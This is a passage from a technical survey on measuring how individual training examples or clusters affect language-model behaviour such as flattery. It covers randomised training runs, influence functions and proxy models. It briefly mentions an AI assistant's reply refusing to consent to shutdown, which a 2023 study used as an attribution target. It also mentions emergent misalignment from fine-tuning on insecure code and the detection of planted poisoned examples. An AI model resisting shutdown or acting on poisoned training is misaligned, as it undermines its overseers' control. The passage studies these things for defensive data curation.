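Many runs are expensive, so Even and colleagues ask what a single run can establish. Their procedure flips a fair coin for each of n texts, adds the chosen ones to the training set, trains one model, and records how well it predicts each text. The outcome Yᵢ is the negative of the model's loss on text i, scaled to a range of length 1. They define its potential outcomes with every other text left at its random assignment:

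Yᵢ(a) = Yᵢ(A₁, …, Aᵢ₋₁, a, Aᵢ₊₁, …, Aₙ)

The estimate τ̂ of the average effect is the mean outcome of the included texts minus the mean outcome of the excluded ones. Because random coin flips decide which texts are included, the two groups differ only by chance before training. In an ordinary trial, the chance errors of separate patients largely cancel out. Here, all n outcomes come from the same model, so a quirk of one training run can shift many of them together. Adding more texts might therefore not bring the estimate closer to the true average effect, τ.

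Even and colleagues replace the no-interference assumption with two limits on how sensitive the training algorithm is to a single text. Let D and D′ be training sets that differ in one text, let 𝒜(D) be the model that results from training on D, and let L be the loss. The algorithm is α-error stable if swapping that text changes the expected loss on a fresh text X by at most α:

|E[L(𝒜(D), X)] − E[L(𝒜(D′), X)]| ≤ α

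It is β-uniform training stable if the swap changes the loss on every other training text xₖ by at most β:

|L(𝒜(D), xₖ) − L(𝒜(D′), xₖ)| ≤ β

Under both conditions, they prove that the estimate satisfies the following bound, up to a constant factor, with a probability of failure that shrinks in proportion to e⁻ᵗ:

|τ̂ − τ| ≤ √(t/n) + α√(nt) + β√(nt)

The first term is sampling error, which shrinks as n grows. The other two come from interference and grow with n, because each additional coin flip disturbs the shared model more. Both α and β must therefore be well below 1/√n. With 10,000 texts, and ignoring t and the constants, the sampling term is 0.01. If α is 0.000001, interference through α adds 0.0001. If α is 0.001, it adds 0.1, ten times the sampling error.

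For some simple models, such as regularised linear regression, α is about 1/N, where N is the number of training texts. In Even and colleagues' tests of linear regression on synthetic data, results from one run nearly matched results from many. Neural networks are not α-error stable in general, but they are under certain conditions on the loss if training stops early. β is zero for a model that fits every training text perfectly, because its loss on each text stays at the minimum whatever other texts are in the data. A language model pretrained in a single pass is far from fitting its training texts perfectly, so a small β would need another justification.

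The theorem is less useful to a developer who wants to filter data. It bounds the error in an average over texts, but filtering requires an estimate of the effect of each sentence, or at least each kind of sentence. The theorem also assumes a separate outcome for each text. A flattery score describes the whole model, so one training run produces only one score, which can't show how included sentences compare with excluded ones.

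Stability also limits how much any one sentence can affect a behaviour score. Even and colleagues can find a large effect under a stable algorithm because training on a text can greatly reduce the loss on that text while barely affecting the loss on others. Behaviour scores allow no such exception, because if swapping any one sentence changes the score by at most α, no sentence's effect relative to its replacement can exceed α. An α small enough to make interference harmless would therefore also make individual effects smaller than the sampling error.

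Researchers can still test several groups of sentences in a single run if each group has its own outcome. Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten experiments in one pretraining run, changing 1.8% of the data in total. They call experiments independent if the outcome of each has the same distribution no matter which of the others are in the run.

To test this in advance, they took a partly trained model and trained it for a few more steps, with the data for one experiment making up about 1% of the total. They did this for each experiment, measuring the outcomes of all the experiments each time. An effect on another experiment's outcome is a sign of interference. They found none among their ten experiments, but the method did detect it between benchmarks. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge set by 6.2 percentage points.

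Short tests like these could miss interactions that develop over a full run. Bordt and Pawelczyk also advise care when two experiments target similar behaviours, and this applies to a developer comparing a thousand sentences for their effect on flattery.

### Adding up single-sentence effects

Most scoring methods assume additivity, which means that the effect of removing a group S is the sum of the effects of removing its members:

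effect(S) = Σ effect(i), summed over every i in S

*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) explains that assuming additivity lets a developer score each example once and then take the top M for any M, but that this procedure ignores all interactions between examples. Additivity failed for the near-duplicate sentences in the previous section.

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, explain that influence functions are additive because they approximate an example's effect by the slope of the outcome as the example's weight changes. Slopes add up even when the effects of real retraining do not. Heo and colleagues add a term for each pair of examples, which lowers the score of a candidate that would push the model in the same direction as examples already chosen.

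They used both versions to select 13,534 examples from a pool of about 270,000, then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, on each selection. Across seven tests of reasoning and reading, the model trained on the additive selection averaged 57.3, compared with 63.0 for random selection and 66.9 with the pairwise term. On school mathematics problems, it scored 19.4, compared with 46.8 for random selection. Selecting examples with scores that ignore interactions can therefore give worse results than selecting at random, at least for this kind of ability.

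Summed influence scores can still rank groups of examples in nearly the right order while badly misestimating the size of their effects, according to a 2019 finding cited in *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026).

Thresholds are a more serious problem. Suppose a training set contains 100 similar sentences, and the model flatters on an extra 40% of prompts if at least 50 of the sentences are present, but on no extra prompts otherwise. Removing all 100 lowers the flattery score by 40 points, but removing any one changes nothing, because 99 remain. Adding one to a set that contains none of the others also changes nothing. A sentence makes a difference only when exactly 49 of the other 99 are present.

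| Estimand | Effect of one sentence (points) | Sum over 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 0 | 0 |
| AME, p = 0.9 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| AME, p = 1/2 | 3.2 | 318 |
| Shapley value | 0.4 | 40 |

At p = 1/2, there is about an 8% chance that exactly 49 of the others are present, so each sentence's average marginal effect is 8% of 40 points, or 3.2 points. The average marginal effect therefore detects the sentences at p = 1/2 but misses them at p = 0.9. The Shapley values add up to the right total by construction, but they don't predict the effect of a partial deletion, because deleting 50 sentences changes nothing and deleting a 51st removes the whole effect. A pairwise correction calculated at the full training set would not help either, because a small change in any pair of weights there leaves the score unchanged.

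Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) measured a threshold of this kind in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They mixed invented biographies into web text and tested whether models could recall the facts. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 10% to 25% of the data, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. At a 20% share, recall stayed near zero even when training ran long enough for the model to see each biography about 3,000 times. Gu and colleagues argue that a model with limited capacity stores whatever reduces its total loss most, which excludes rare facts until they become common enough.

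The evidence for thresholds in behaviour is weaker. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers. Safety and accuracy had already fallen sharply at 10% incorrect data, and they could deteriorate by a factor of ten or more once the share passed 10% to 25%. The decline is steep, but these results do not establish a sudden jump.

A developer can test additivity by deleting groups of several sizes, retraining, and comparing each group's effect with the sum of its individual scores. If large deletions have a much larger effect than that sum, the developer should score each cluster of similar sentences as a unit.

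### Using an effect measured somewhere else

Developers often measure effects on a small model, an earlier checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) or a different data mixture, then use the results to filter data for the model they care about. This requires a transport assumption. Let ψ be the target training recipe, meaning everything the developer controls about training, and let ψ′ be the recipe used for the measurement. König and colleagues state the assumption as an equality of treatment effects:

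τ(ψ) = τ(ψ′)

A somewhat weaker assumption is enough for choosing sentences, namely that the sentences rank in the same order under both recipes and the same ones have harmful effects.

Model size can break even this weaker condition. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and the effect was concentrated in DeepSeek and Qwen models with more than 200 billion parameters. A developer who tested the same data on a small model could have concluded that it was safe. Gu and colleagues' threshold also falls as models grow, so larger models start to learn the biographies at a lower share of the mixture. Small models do predict some outcomes well, especially pretraining loss.

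An earlier checkpoint is the right size but may be at the wrong stage of training. In Lee and colleagues' network, "dog" would have scored as helpful for learning "sparrow" early in training and as harmful later.

Using one stage of training as a proxy for another is also risky. Researchers often fine-tune a finished model for several passes to estimate the effect a document would have in pretraining, where it typically appears once. König and colleagues point out that this tends to exaggerate how much private information a model leaks, because models memorise repeated text more strongly and often forget text that appeared only once, early in pretraining.

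Filtering changes the mixture, and with it the effects of the remaining examples. In the threshold example, each of the 100 sentences starts with a leave-one-out effect of zero. After a developer deletes 50 of them, each remaining sentence has an effect of 40 points. The original scores would be useless for choosing the next deletion, so the developer needs to recalculate them after each large round of filtering.

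Experiments on small models cannot by themselves show that their results transfer to larger ones. König and colleagues say that researchers have to check this with larger-scale experiments. For a filter, that could mean removing a few groups of sentences from the target model's data and comparing the resulting changes in behaviour with the predicted ones.

| Assumption | Threat in language-model training | Check | Remedy |
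|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Repetition, order, learning rate and paraphrases change what "including" means | Compare a sentence's estimated effect across positions and settings | Fix the recipe, reshuffle for each run, and treat paraphrases as one unit |
| Exchangeability | Curation rules select sentences that differ in other ways | Train a classifier to tell included from excluded sentences | Include sentences at random, or adjust for features that existed before training |
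| Positivity | Rules always admit or always reject some kinds of text | Look for propensity scores near 0 or 1 and for missing kinds of text | Make random exceptions to the filter, or limit the claim to text found on both sides |
| No interference | All examples change the same parameters | Train on one group and measure the outcomes of the others | Randomise over many runs, or use one run with separate outcomes and a stable algorithm |
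| Additivity | Near-duplicates and thresholds | Delete groups of several sizes and compare the results with summed scores | Score clusters, and average over several subset sizes |
| Transport | Size, stage of training and data mixture change the effect | Repeat a few removals on the target model | Score on a model close to the target, and rescore after each round of filtering |

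## Measuring effects by training on random subsets

A developer who can afford many training runs can measure effects directly, by choosing at random which examples each run includes and comparing the resulting models:

1. Choose the units to score, such as single responses or clusters of similar ones, and an inclusion probability p, such as 1/2.
2. For each run, include every unit with probability p, independently of the others, and save the list.
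3. Train a model on each list from the same starting point and with the same settings.
4. Measure every model's behaviour score on the same prompts.
5. Regress the scores on inclusion, which means finding the coefficients β that make the following equation fit best.

Yₘ = β₀ + Σᵢ βᵢAᵢₘ + errorₘ

Here Yₘ is the score from run m, and Aᵢₘ is 1 if run m included unit i and 0 otherwise. The coefficient βᵢ is the estimated effect of unit i.

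Suppose 104 of 200 runs included a cluster of apologetic replies. The models from those runs flatter on 31.9% of prompts on average, and the models from the other 96 runs on 30.8%, so the estimated effect of the cluster is 1.1 percentage points. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% margin of error is about 0.55 points, so the developer can be fairly confident that the cluster increases flattery.

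The same 200 runs also give an estimate for every other cluster, since each run includes some clusters and leaves out others. The developer can also study other behaviours by testing the trained models on new prompts.

### Why random inclusion removes confounding

The coin flips don't depend on a unit's topic, length or quality, or on which other units the run includes. Let S be the set of other units in a run. S has the same distribution whether or not the run includes unit i, so the average score of the runs with i estimates E[U(S ∪ {i})], and the average score of the runs without it estimates E[U(S)]. The difference between these two expectations is the average marginal effect (AME) of unit i at inclusion probability p.

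With an ordinary filter, S would differ between the two groups, and that difference would confound the comparison.

### Estimating thousands of effects at once

An ordinary regression with one coefficient per training example needs at least as many training runs as there are examples, and a training set may contain 50,000. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* describes a method that needs fewer runs.

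Its estimator draws a new p for each run from a grid of values, so that the runs cover several subset sizes. This creates a complication. When p is high, a run includes most units, so the inclusion of one unit becomes correlated with the inclusion of the others. The estimator therefore replaces the 0s and 1s with a different code:

X = 1/p if the run includes the unit, and X = −1/(1 − p) if it does not

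For any given p, the average of X is p × 1/p − (1 − p) × 1/(1 − p) = 0, which makes the codes for different units uncorrelated. The average of X times the score Y is also simple:

E[XY | p] = E[Y | p, included] − E[Y | p, excluded]

The right-hand side is the unit's effect at that p, and averaging it over the grid gives the AME. The variance of X is v = E[1/(p(1 − p))], and a regression coefficient equals E[XY] divided by v, so multiplying each coefficient by v recovers the AME. Values of p very close to 0 or 1 would make v very large, so the researchers leave them out, even when approximating the Shapley value, which in principle uses the whole range.

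To use fewer runs than examples, the researchers assume sparsity, meaning that only a small number k of the N examples have an effect. They fit the coefficients with LASSO, a form of regression that penalizes the total size of the coefficients and so sets most of them to zero. They prove that the error with M runs is at most a constant times √(k log N / M). O(k log N) runs are therefore enough for a given accuracy, whereas earlier methods for Shapley values needed a number that grew at least in proportion to N.

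They tested this by planting a few poisoned examples that taught a model to make a particular mistake, then trying to find them. Precision is the share of flagged units that were really poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned units that the method flagged:

| Data | Units | Poisoned units | Models trained (approx.) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images, trained from scratch | 50,000 | 50 | 12,500 | 96.9% | 54.4% |
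| CIFAR-10 images, fine-tuned from the main model | 50,000 | 50 | 18,700 | 97.5% | 87.1% |
| ImageNet images, grouped by web address | 5,025 | 5 | 740 | 100% | 78.0% |
| Amazon reviews, grouped by user | 1,000 | 11 | 2,600 | 99.0% | 97.3% |

The last three rows used warm starts, meaning that each run took the main model, already trained on all the data, and fine-tuned it on a subset. This saves computing time, but the examples excluded from a run have already influenced its starting point. A developer studying supervised fine-tuning can avoid this problem by starting each run from the pretrained model, which has not yet been trained on the fine-tuning examples.

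Sparsity is a reasonable assumption for planted poison but doubtful for flattery, which may come from thousands of examples that each contribute a little. For N = 50,000, k log₂ N is about 780 if 50 examples matter, but about 78,000 if 5,000 matter, which is more than the number of examples. LASSO also shrinks the coefficients it keeps, so it is better at finding influential examples than at measuring the size of their effects.

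With thousands of coefficients, some will look large by chance. To control these false discoveries, the researchers give every example a "knockoff", a dummy variable that is drawn with the same probability p but doesn't affect the training data. They set negative coefficients to zero, then subtract each knockoff's coefficient from its example's to get a score. An example with no effect is as likely to score below zero as above it, so if 40 examples score above some threshold t and 2 score below −t, about 2 of the 40 are probably false discoveries, a rate of 5%. The method picks the lowest threshold that keeps this estimated rate under a chosen limit.

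Grouping examples by source further reduces the number of runs. Each run includes each source with one probability, then each example from the included sources with another. Using the same trained models for both steps, the researchers first look for sources with an effect, then for individual examples within those sources. They tried this on 300,000 reviewers divided by date into 300 groups, two of which contained poisoned data. With 1,500 runs, the grouped design found about 60% of the poisoned reviewers with almost no false alarms, whereas the ungrouped design had found none.

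### Predicting the result of a removal

*Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) used random subsets of the training data to predict what a model would do if trained on any given subset. A datamodel is a formula for one output, such as how confidently a classifier labels a particular photograph. It adds up one weight for each training example in the subset, and the weights are fitted with LASSO.

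They trained 300,000 small image classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and nearly three million more on other fractions. For new random halves, the datamodels' predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the true outputs, which were averaged over 100 models per subset. The datamodels also predicted the effects of removing between 10 and 1,280 chosen images from the full set, with a correlation of 0.96. This test is harder because the datamodels had never been fitted to such subsets, and it resembles the prediction a developer needs before deleting data.

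The researchers also used datamodels to choose which training images to delete to make the classifier mislabel a given test photograph. For about half of 300 test photographs, they estimated that removing 250 or fewer training images, at most 0.5% of the data, would be enough. When they removed the images they had identified and retrained, the classifier mislabelled over 90% of the 300 photographs.

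Two of their practical findings also apply to language models. They fitted the margin by which the classifier preferred the correct label, because recording only whether it was right discards information about confidence. A flattery score could likewise use the probability of a flattering reply instead of a yes-or-no verdict. They also found that a fit to 300,000 models with no LASSO penalty gave worse predictions than a fit to 10,000 models with a well-chosen penalty.

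Each classifier took 17 seconds to train on one graphics processor (GPU), so training all 300,000 took about 59 days of GPU time. If fine-tuning a language model takes one hour, 300,000 runs would take 34 years.

Largely because retraining takes so much compute, most later attribution methods approximate it with gradients, and randomised training of language models has mainly moved to larger units of data. In *CausalMix*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomised the shares of five kinds of fine-tuning data: coding, mathematics, knowledge, instruction following and safety. For each of 512 runs, they sampled a pool of data, drew the five shares at random, independently of the pool, and trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on 100,000 examples.

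They then estimated how the effect of each share depends on the pool's features, such as its difficulty and writing style. They used double machine learning, which predicts both the score and the shares from these features, subtracts the predictions, and relates what remains of the score to what remains of the shares. The method is useful here because it lets the estimated effect differ from one pool to another. It isn't needed to remove confounding, since the shares were random.

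Tang and colleagues used the estimates to choose a mixture of 800,000 examples for a 7-billion-parameter model. On the kinds of test used for the estimates, the better of their two variants averaged 62.3, compared with 60.0 for a mixture with equal shares of each kind of example. On held-out tests, the equal mixture averaged 49.6, higher than both variants (48.0 and 49.1) and every other method they tried. Random assignment made the estimates valid for the chosen outcome, but the gain did not extend to other outcomes.

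### How many runs an effect needs

Let σ be the standard deviation of scores between runs and τ the true effect of a unit. With M runs and p = 1/2, about M/2 runs include the unit and M/2 leave it out. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of 2σ/√M. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect in a test at the 5% level, the effect must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the test plus 0.84 for the 80%). Solving for M gives:

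M ≈ 31σ²/τ²

This table assumes that σ is 2 points and that each run takes one hour on one GPU:

| Effect to detect (points) | Runs needed | GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 | 1.3 days |
| 1 | 125 | 5 days |
| 0.5 | 500 | 3 weeks |
| 0.1 | 12,500 | 1.4 years |
| 0.01 | 1,250,000 | 143 years |

An effect ten times smaller needs a hundred times as many runs. Choosing a p other than 1/2 also increases the number of runs needed, because the two groups become unequal in size. At p = 0.9, where the subsets are closer to the full training set, the constant rises from 31 to 87.

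Single sentences are likely to fall in the bottom rows. Suppose fine-tuning raises flattery by 20 points and 2,000 examples contribute equally. Each contributes 0.01 points, so detecting the effect of any one example would take more than a million runs. Leaving out one example at a time would take far more in total, with hundreds of thousands of runs for each example. If the developer sorts the 2,000 examples into 20 equal clusters, each cluster has an effect of 1 point, and 125 runs are enough.

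In practice, σ comes from random differences between training runs, from measuring behaviour on a limited number of prompts, and from the other units, whose inclusion also varies from run to run. If a model flatters about 31% of the time, chance in its replies alone gives its score on 1,000 prompts a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. Using 4,000 prompts would halve this error and usually takes much less compute than training more models. Twenty other clusters with effects of 1 point each would alone add a standard deviation of about 2.2 points at p = 1/2, but the regression can account for this part if there are comfortably more runs than clusters.

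Some published differences are far too small for a few runs to detect. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) scored 62,562 reasoning examples on how well structured they were and fine-tuned a model on the best 15,607. That model averaged 69.5, compared with 69.0 for a model trained on the same number of random examples. The paper had predicted a gain of more than 2 points, and reports the difference as 0.31σ. If σ is the spread between runs, confirming a difference that small would take over 300 runs. In an earlier comparison, smaller selections seemed to do better, but they also came from different versions of the corpus, so their size may not have been the reason.

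Small experiments can detect large effects. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) studied 17 physical mechanisms that Qwen3-8B, an open model, handled badly when a familiar formula stopped applying. Each training run randomly assigned 0, 1, 2 or 4 worked examples to each mechanism. Accuracy was measured separately for each mechanism, so two random seeds provided 34 observations. Eight had no worked examples and 26 had at least one, which is enough to detect an effect slightly larger than the standard deviation between observations. The criterion, set in advance, was a gain of at least 30 percentage points with a lower confidence bound above zero. A single sentence is unlikely to change a general trait such as flattery by that much.

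### One passage, measured directly

Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, measured the effect of a single passage by training models with and without it. They trained 32 GPT-2 models, each with 124 million parameters, from scratch on 2.5 billion tokens of web text, using eight random seeds in each of four conditions. The seed fixed a model's starting parameters and the order of its data.

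Three of the four conditions replaced one of the 256 rows of text in the batch at step 200 of 9,536, when the learning rate peaked. The new row contained a 194-token passage, which was either prose about a person who appears four times in the training data, matching prose about an invented person, or random keyboard characters. The fourth condition changed nothing. Models with the same seed were bit-for-bit identical until that step.

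To measure what a model had learned from a passage, they compared its loss on that passage with the loss of a model trained on the other prose passage in the same place. Fifty steps after the replacement, the models trained on the passage had a lower loss on it, by 0.039 nats per token for the passage about the invented person and 0.044 nats for the one about the real person. A nat is the unit of loss calculated with natural logarithms, and a loss 0.039 nats lower means that the model gave each token a probability about 4% higher on average. The loss was lower in all eight seeds for both passages.

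By the end of training, neither effect was detectable. The estimates were 0.0095 nats for the invented person (p-value 0.25) and −0.0093 nats for the real one (p-value 0.71). The smallest effects the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting were 0.025 and 0.079 nats, respectively.

The null result for the invented person is more informative than the one for the real person. The early effect for the invented person was 1.6 times the final minimum detectable effect, so the experiment would probably have detected it if it had persisted at full size. The early effect for the real person was 0.044, well below the minimum of 0.079, so it could have persisted unnoticed. Speck and Shepard did not plan these measurements in advance.

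The results depended heavily on the comparison used. One group of injected models differed significantly from the unchanged models at the end of training, by 0.052 nats, on a passage the group had never read. Replacing a row had changed the rest of training, whatever the new row contained. Even random characters moved the final parameters a long way. On average, the distance between an injected model and its unchanged twin was 44% of the distance between two models with different seeds. A developer therefore can't judge a sentence's effect by how far the parameters move, and should compare it with the effect of another sentence in the same position.

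The experiment is weaker evidence about fine-tuning than its title may suggest. The passage appeared once, 2% of the way through training, and the model then had more than 9,000 steps to forget it. A company fine-tuning for three passes over 50,000 examples, with 128 examples per batch, takes about 1,170 steps and trains on every example again in the last 390. An effect visible after 50 steps might well survive to the end of such a run, at least for examples that come late in the last pass.

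However, Speck and Shepard measured loss on the passage itself, where its effect should be easiest to find. An effect on flattery in unrelated conversations would probably be much smaller. Each run took 9.8 hours, so testing three short texts took about 314 hours in total. The result supports scoring groups, but the experiment tested only one small model at one point in training. It also doesn't show that single fine-tuning examples have no effect.

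### Using smaller models

A developer can use less compute per run by training a small proxy model and assuming that the data affects the larger model in the same way. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested this assumption by training models of several sizes on ten datasets. Six came from single sources, such as Wikipedia or scientific papers, and data-selection methods produced the other four.

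They compared models with 57 million parameters to models with 760 million, which took 175 times as much computing power to train. For each test set, they calculated how much of the variation in the large models' loss across the ten datasets could be predicted from the small models' loss:

| Test set | Share of variation predicted (R²) |
|---|---|
| C4 (web text) | 0.99 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the likely next event) | 0.99 |
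| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 0.97 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 0.97 |
| The Pile (mixed text) | 0.89 |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 0.65 |

On some tests, small models were useful proxies even though their answers were no better than guesses, because their loss still varied with the training data. Still smaller models, with 40 million parameters, were unreliable proxies on both SQuAD and TriviaQA.

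If a proxy takes 1/175 of the computing power, 12,500 proxy runs take about as much as 71 full runs. This would make effects of 0.1 points measurable if they are the same size in both models and the proxy's scores are no noisier. But Khaddaj and colleagues compared whole datasets, which differ far more than two training sets that are identical except for one sentence. They also measured loss rather than behaviour, and a small model may be unable to show the behaviour, as with the emergent misalignment that appeared mainly in very large models.

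The proxy's training settings can also change which dataset gives better results. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained GPT-2 models with 125 million parameters on two versions of a web corpus, one with duplicates removed more strictly. The original version gave better results at one learning rate, but the stricter version did better at a slightly higher one.

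They explain the reversal by looking at one training step with learning rate η. If g is the gradient of the training loss, g_val the gradient of the loss on the test text, and H the curvature of the test loss, the step changes the test loss by approximately:

−η g_val · g + (η²/2) gᵀHg

The first term is larger when the training and test texts push the parameters in the same direction. The second term grows with the square of the learning rate, so at ordinary learning rates it can outweigh the first and change which dataset looks better.

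Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training proxies at a very low learning rate, which makes the second term negligible. They ranked 23 datasets with the small GPT-2 model and compared this ranking with one from a billion-parameter model, whose settings they tuned separately for each dataset. Lowering the proxy's learning rate from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ raised the rank correlation above 0.95.

This fix may work less well for studying behaviour. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, lowering the learning rate removed most emergent misalignment, so a proxy trained at a very low learning rate could make harmful data look safe.

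### Showing an example in the prompt

Developers can also save money by avoiding training. Language models can pick up a pattern from examples in their prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. A developer can therefore compare a model's behaviour with and without a candidate example in the prompt.

Zhou and colleagues used this idea to estimate AMEs for 1,000 examples. They drew 100 random subsets with p between 0.1 and 0.4, prompted the model with each one in ten different orders, and recorded accuracy on a small validation set. They fitted the results with elastic net, a relative of LASSO that shrinks coefficients less and works better when examples are correlated.

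One hundred subsets are few for 1,000 examples. Even at p = 1/2, the power formula implies that they could reliably detect only effects larger than about half the standard deviation between prompts. The regression could also count an example as included when the model never saw it, because subsets contained 100 to 400 examples on average and the researchers cut off prompts that were too long. Choosing the highest-valued examples still improved accuracy on separate test questions, so the estimates evidently contained some useful information.

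Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *RICO*, went further and fine-tuned models on the examples that helped most in the prompt. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, on the reference answers to 1,020 varied tasks. A longer prompt tends to lower perplexity even when its content is meaningless, so a plain comparison with and without the example would favour long examples. They therefore compared each candidate T with random text of the same length:

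score(T) = average over tasks of [perplexity with random text − perplexity with T] / perplexity with neither

The random text serves as a control, like the placebo in a drug trial. To avoid testing every candidate on every task, the researchers scored a sample of the data and trained a classifier on 4,500 examples to recognise high-scoring ones. They then used the classifier to select 15% of Alpaca, a collection of 52,002 instruction-response pairs.

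Llama-3.1-8B averaged 43.4 on twelve benchmarks after fine-tuning on the selected 15% of Alpaca, compared with 38.0 after fine-tuning on the full set. A random 15% gave 40.5, so 2.5 points of the improvement came from using less data and the other 2.9 from selection. On the older LLaMA2-7B, the selected 15% did no better than the full set.

Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, asked directly whether examples that help in a prompt also help in fine-tuning. They tested each candidate on a varied group of related but difficult instructions, then picked the candidates that helped most, skipping any too similar to one already chosen. Their main experiments compared the resulting models with models trained on the full data or on other selections, which leaves open how a random selection would have done. A further experiment on medical questions did include random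 selection, with 30% of the data in each case:

| Model | Test | All data | Random 30% | Selected 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MedMCQA | 40.5 | 32.3 | 39.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MedQA | 44.2 | 29.5 | 46.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU-med | 71.3 | 45.7 | 65.3 |
| Mistral-7B | MedMCQA | 36.6 | 33.1 | 37.1 |
| Mistral-7B | MedQA | 34.3 | 37.0 | 39.5 |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU-med | 51.7 | 36.0 | 50.0 |

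The selected examples beat the random ones in all six comparisons, and beat the full data in three. This is fairly good evidence that in-context scores carry information about fine-tuning, although the rule against similar examples could explain part of the advantage.

Measuring an example's effect in context misses most of what happens in training. The model's parameters stay fixed, so the test can't show how the effect builds up over several passes, fades as the model trains on other data, or depends on the learning rate. A prompt also holds far fewer examples than a training set, so the test misses the effects of near-duplicates and thresholds. The model may copy the format or tone of an example in the prompt without any lasting change in its behavior. Conversely, showing a model one example of insecure code may not reveal the emergent misalignment that fine-tuning on such code can cause.

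Yang and colleagues, and Han and Huang, also selected data for general ability and instruction following, which may be easier to predict from in-context scores than flattery or honesty. A developer interested in flattery or honesty could use in-context scores to sort examples into clusters with high and low predicted effects, then do about 125 fine-tuning runs, each on a random subset of the clusters. That would be enough to detect effects of 1 point and to test whether the scores had predicted them.

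## Approximating effects with gradients

Measuring one sentence's effect on flattery by training models on random subsets of the data could take more than a million training runs. Gradient methods estimate the effects of all the sentences from a single run and some further calculation. A gradient lists how fast a quantity, such as the loss on a reply, changes as each of the model's parameters changes. These methods combine each training example's gradient with the gradient of the outcome to predict how the outcome would change if the example had slightly more or less weight in training.

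### The influence function

Suppose training finds the parameters θ* that minimise the average loss J(θ) = (1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) over N examples. Now give one example, z, a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises J(θ) + εL(z, θ) instead. Call the new best parameters θ*(ε). The gradient is zero at a minimum:

∇J(θ*(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ*(ε)) = 0

This holds for every small ε, so the left-hand side stays at zero as ε changes. Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε = 0 gives:

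H · dθ*/dε + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which records how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Solving for dθ*/dε and multiplying by the gradient of the outcome f gives the influence of z on f:

I(z) = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The vector −∇L(z, θ*) is a step in the direction that lowers the example's own loss fastest. The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, adjusts this step for the rest of the training set by shortening it in directions where the average loss would rise steeply and lengthening it where the average loss is nearly flat. ∇f converts the adjusted step into a change in the outcome.

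Suppose a model has one parameter, and raising it lowers the example's loss at a rate of 2 (so ∇L = −2) and raises the flattery score at a rate of 0.3. If the curvature H is 4, the influence is −0.3 × ¼ × (−2) = 0.15. This is a rate per unit of weight, and each of the N examples has a weight of 1/N. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), which introduced the method to deep learning, therefore treats removing an example as changing its weight by ε = −1/N. With 50,000 examples, removing this one would lower the flattery score by 0.15/50,000, or 0.000003.

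With this sign convention, a positive influence means that including the example raises f. If f measures flattery, the developer should remove examples with positive scores. If f is instead the loss on a flattering reply, the developer should keep them, because a higher loss means the reply is less likely. Some papers define ε as a reduction in weight, which removes the minus sign from the formula.

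The outcome must have a gradient, so researchers usually choose the log-probability of a particular reply. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training passages shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential passages were closer to the reply in meaning. One was about a man trying to survive while dying of thirst. Influence was also spread over many passages, which suggests that deleting a small number of them may not remove a habit such as flattery.

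To save computation, a developer calculates ∇fᵀH⁻¹ once for each outcome, then multiplies it by each example's gradient. Calculating the gradients for 50,000 fine-tuning examples takes about as much computation as one more pass over the data. Doing so for a whole pretraining corpus would take as much as pretraining itself, so the 2023 researchers searched only part of theirs. For some replies, they considered just the 10,000 passages with the best keyword match, and they warn that this biases the results.

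### What the formula estimates in a real model

The derivation assumes that the average loss has a single lowest point, that training reached it, and that the loss curves upward in every direction from there. Large models generally meet none of these conditions. Many parameter settings fit the data equally well, so the loss is flat in some directions and H has no inverse. Developers also stop training early to save computing power and avoid overfitting, and the loss may still curve downward in some directions at that point. In the one-parameter example, a curvature of 0 would mean dividing by zero, and a curvature of −4 would reverse the sign of the score.

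In practice, researchers replace H with G + λI, where G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian and λ is a small positive constant. G keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the model's outputs but treats those outputs as a linear function of the parameters. For the usual losses, G never has negative curvature, so adding λ to the curvature in every direction, called damping, guarantees an inverse.

These changes also alter the quantity that the formula estimates. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, identify it as the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which describes a small edit to the finished model. To find the effect of removing z, start from the finished parameters θˢ and choose the θ that minimises:

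(1/N) Σᵢ D(predictions of θ on zᵢ, predictions of θˢ on zᵢ) − εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

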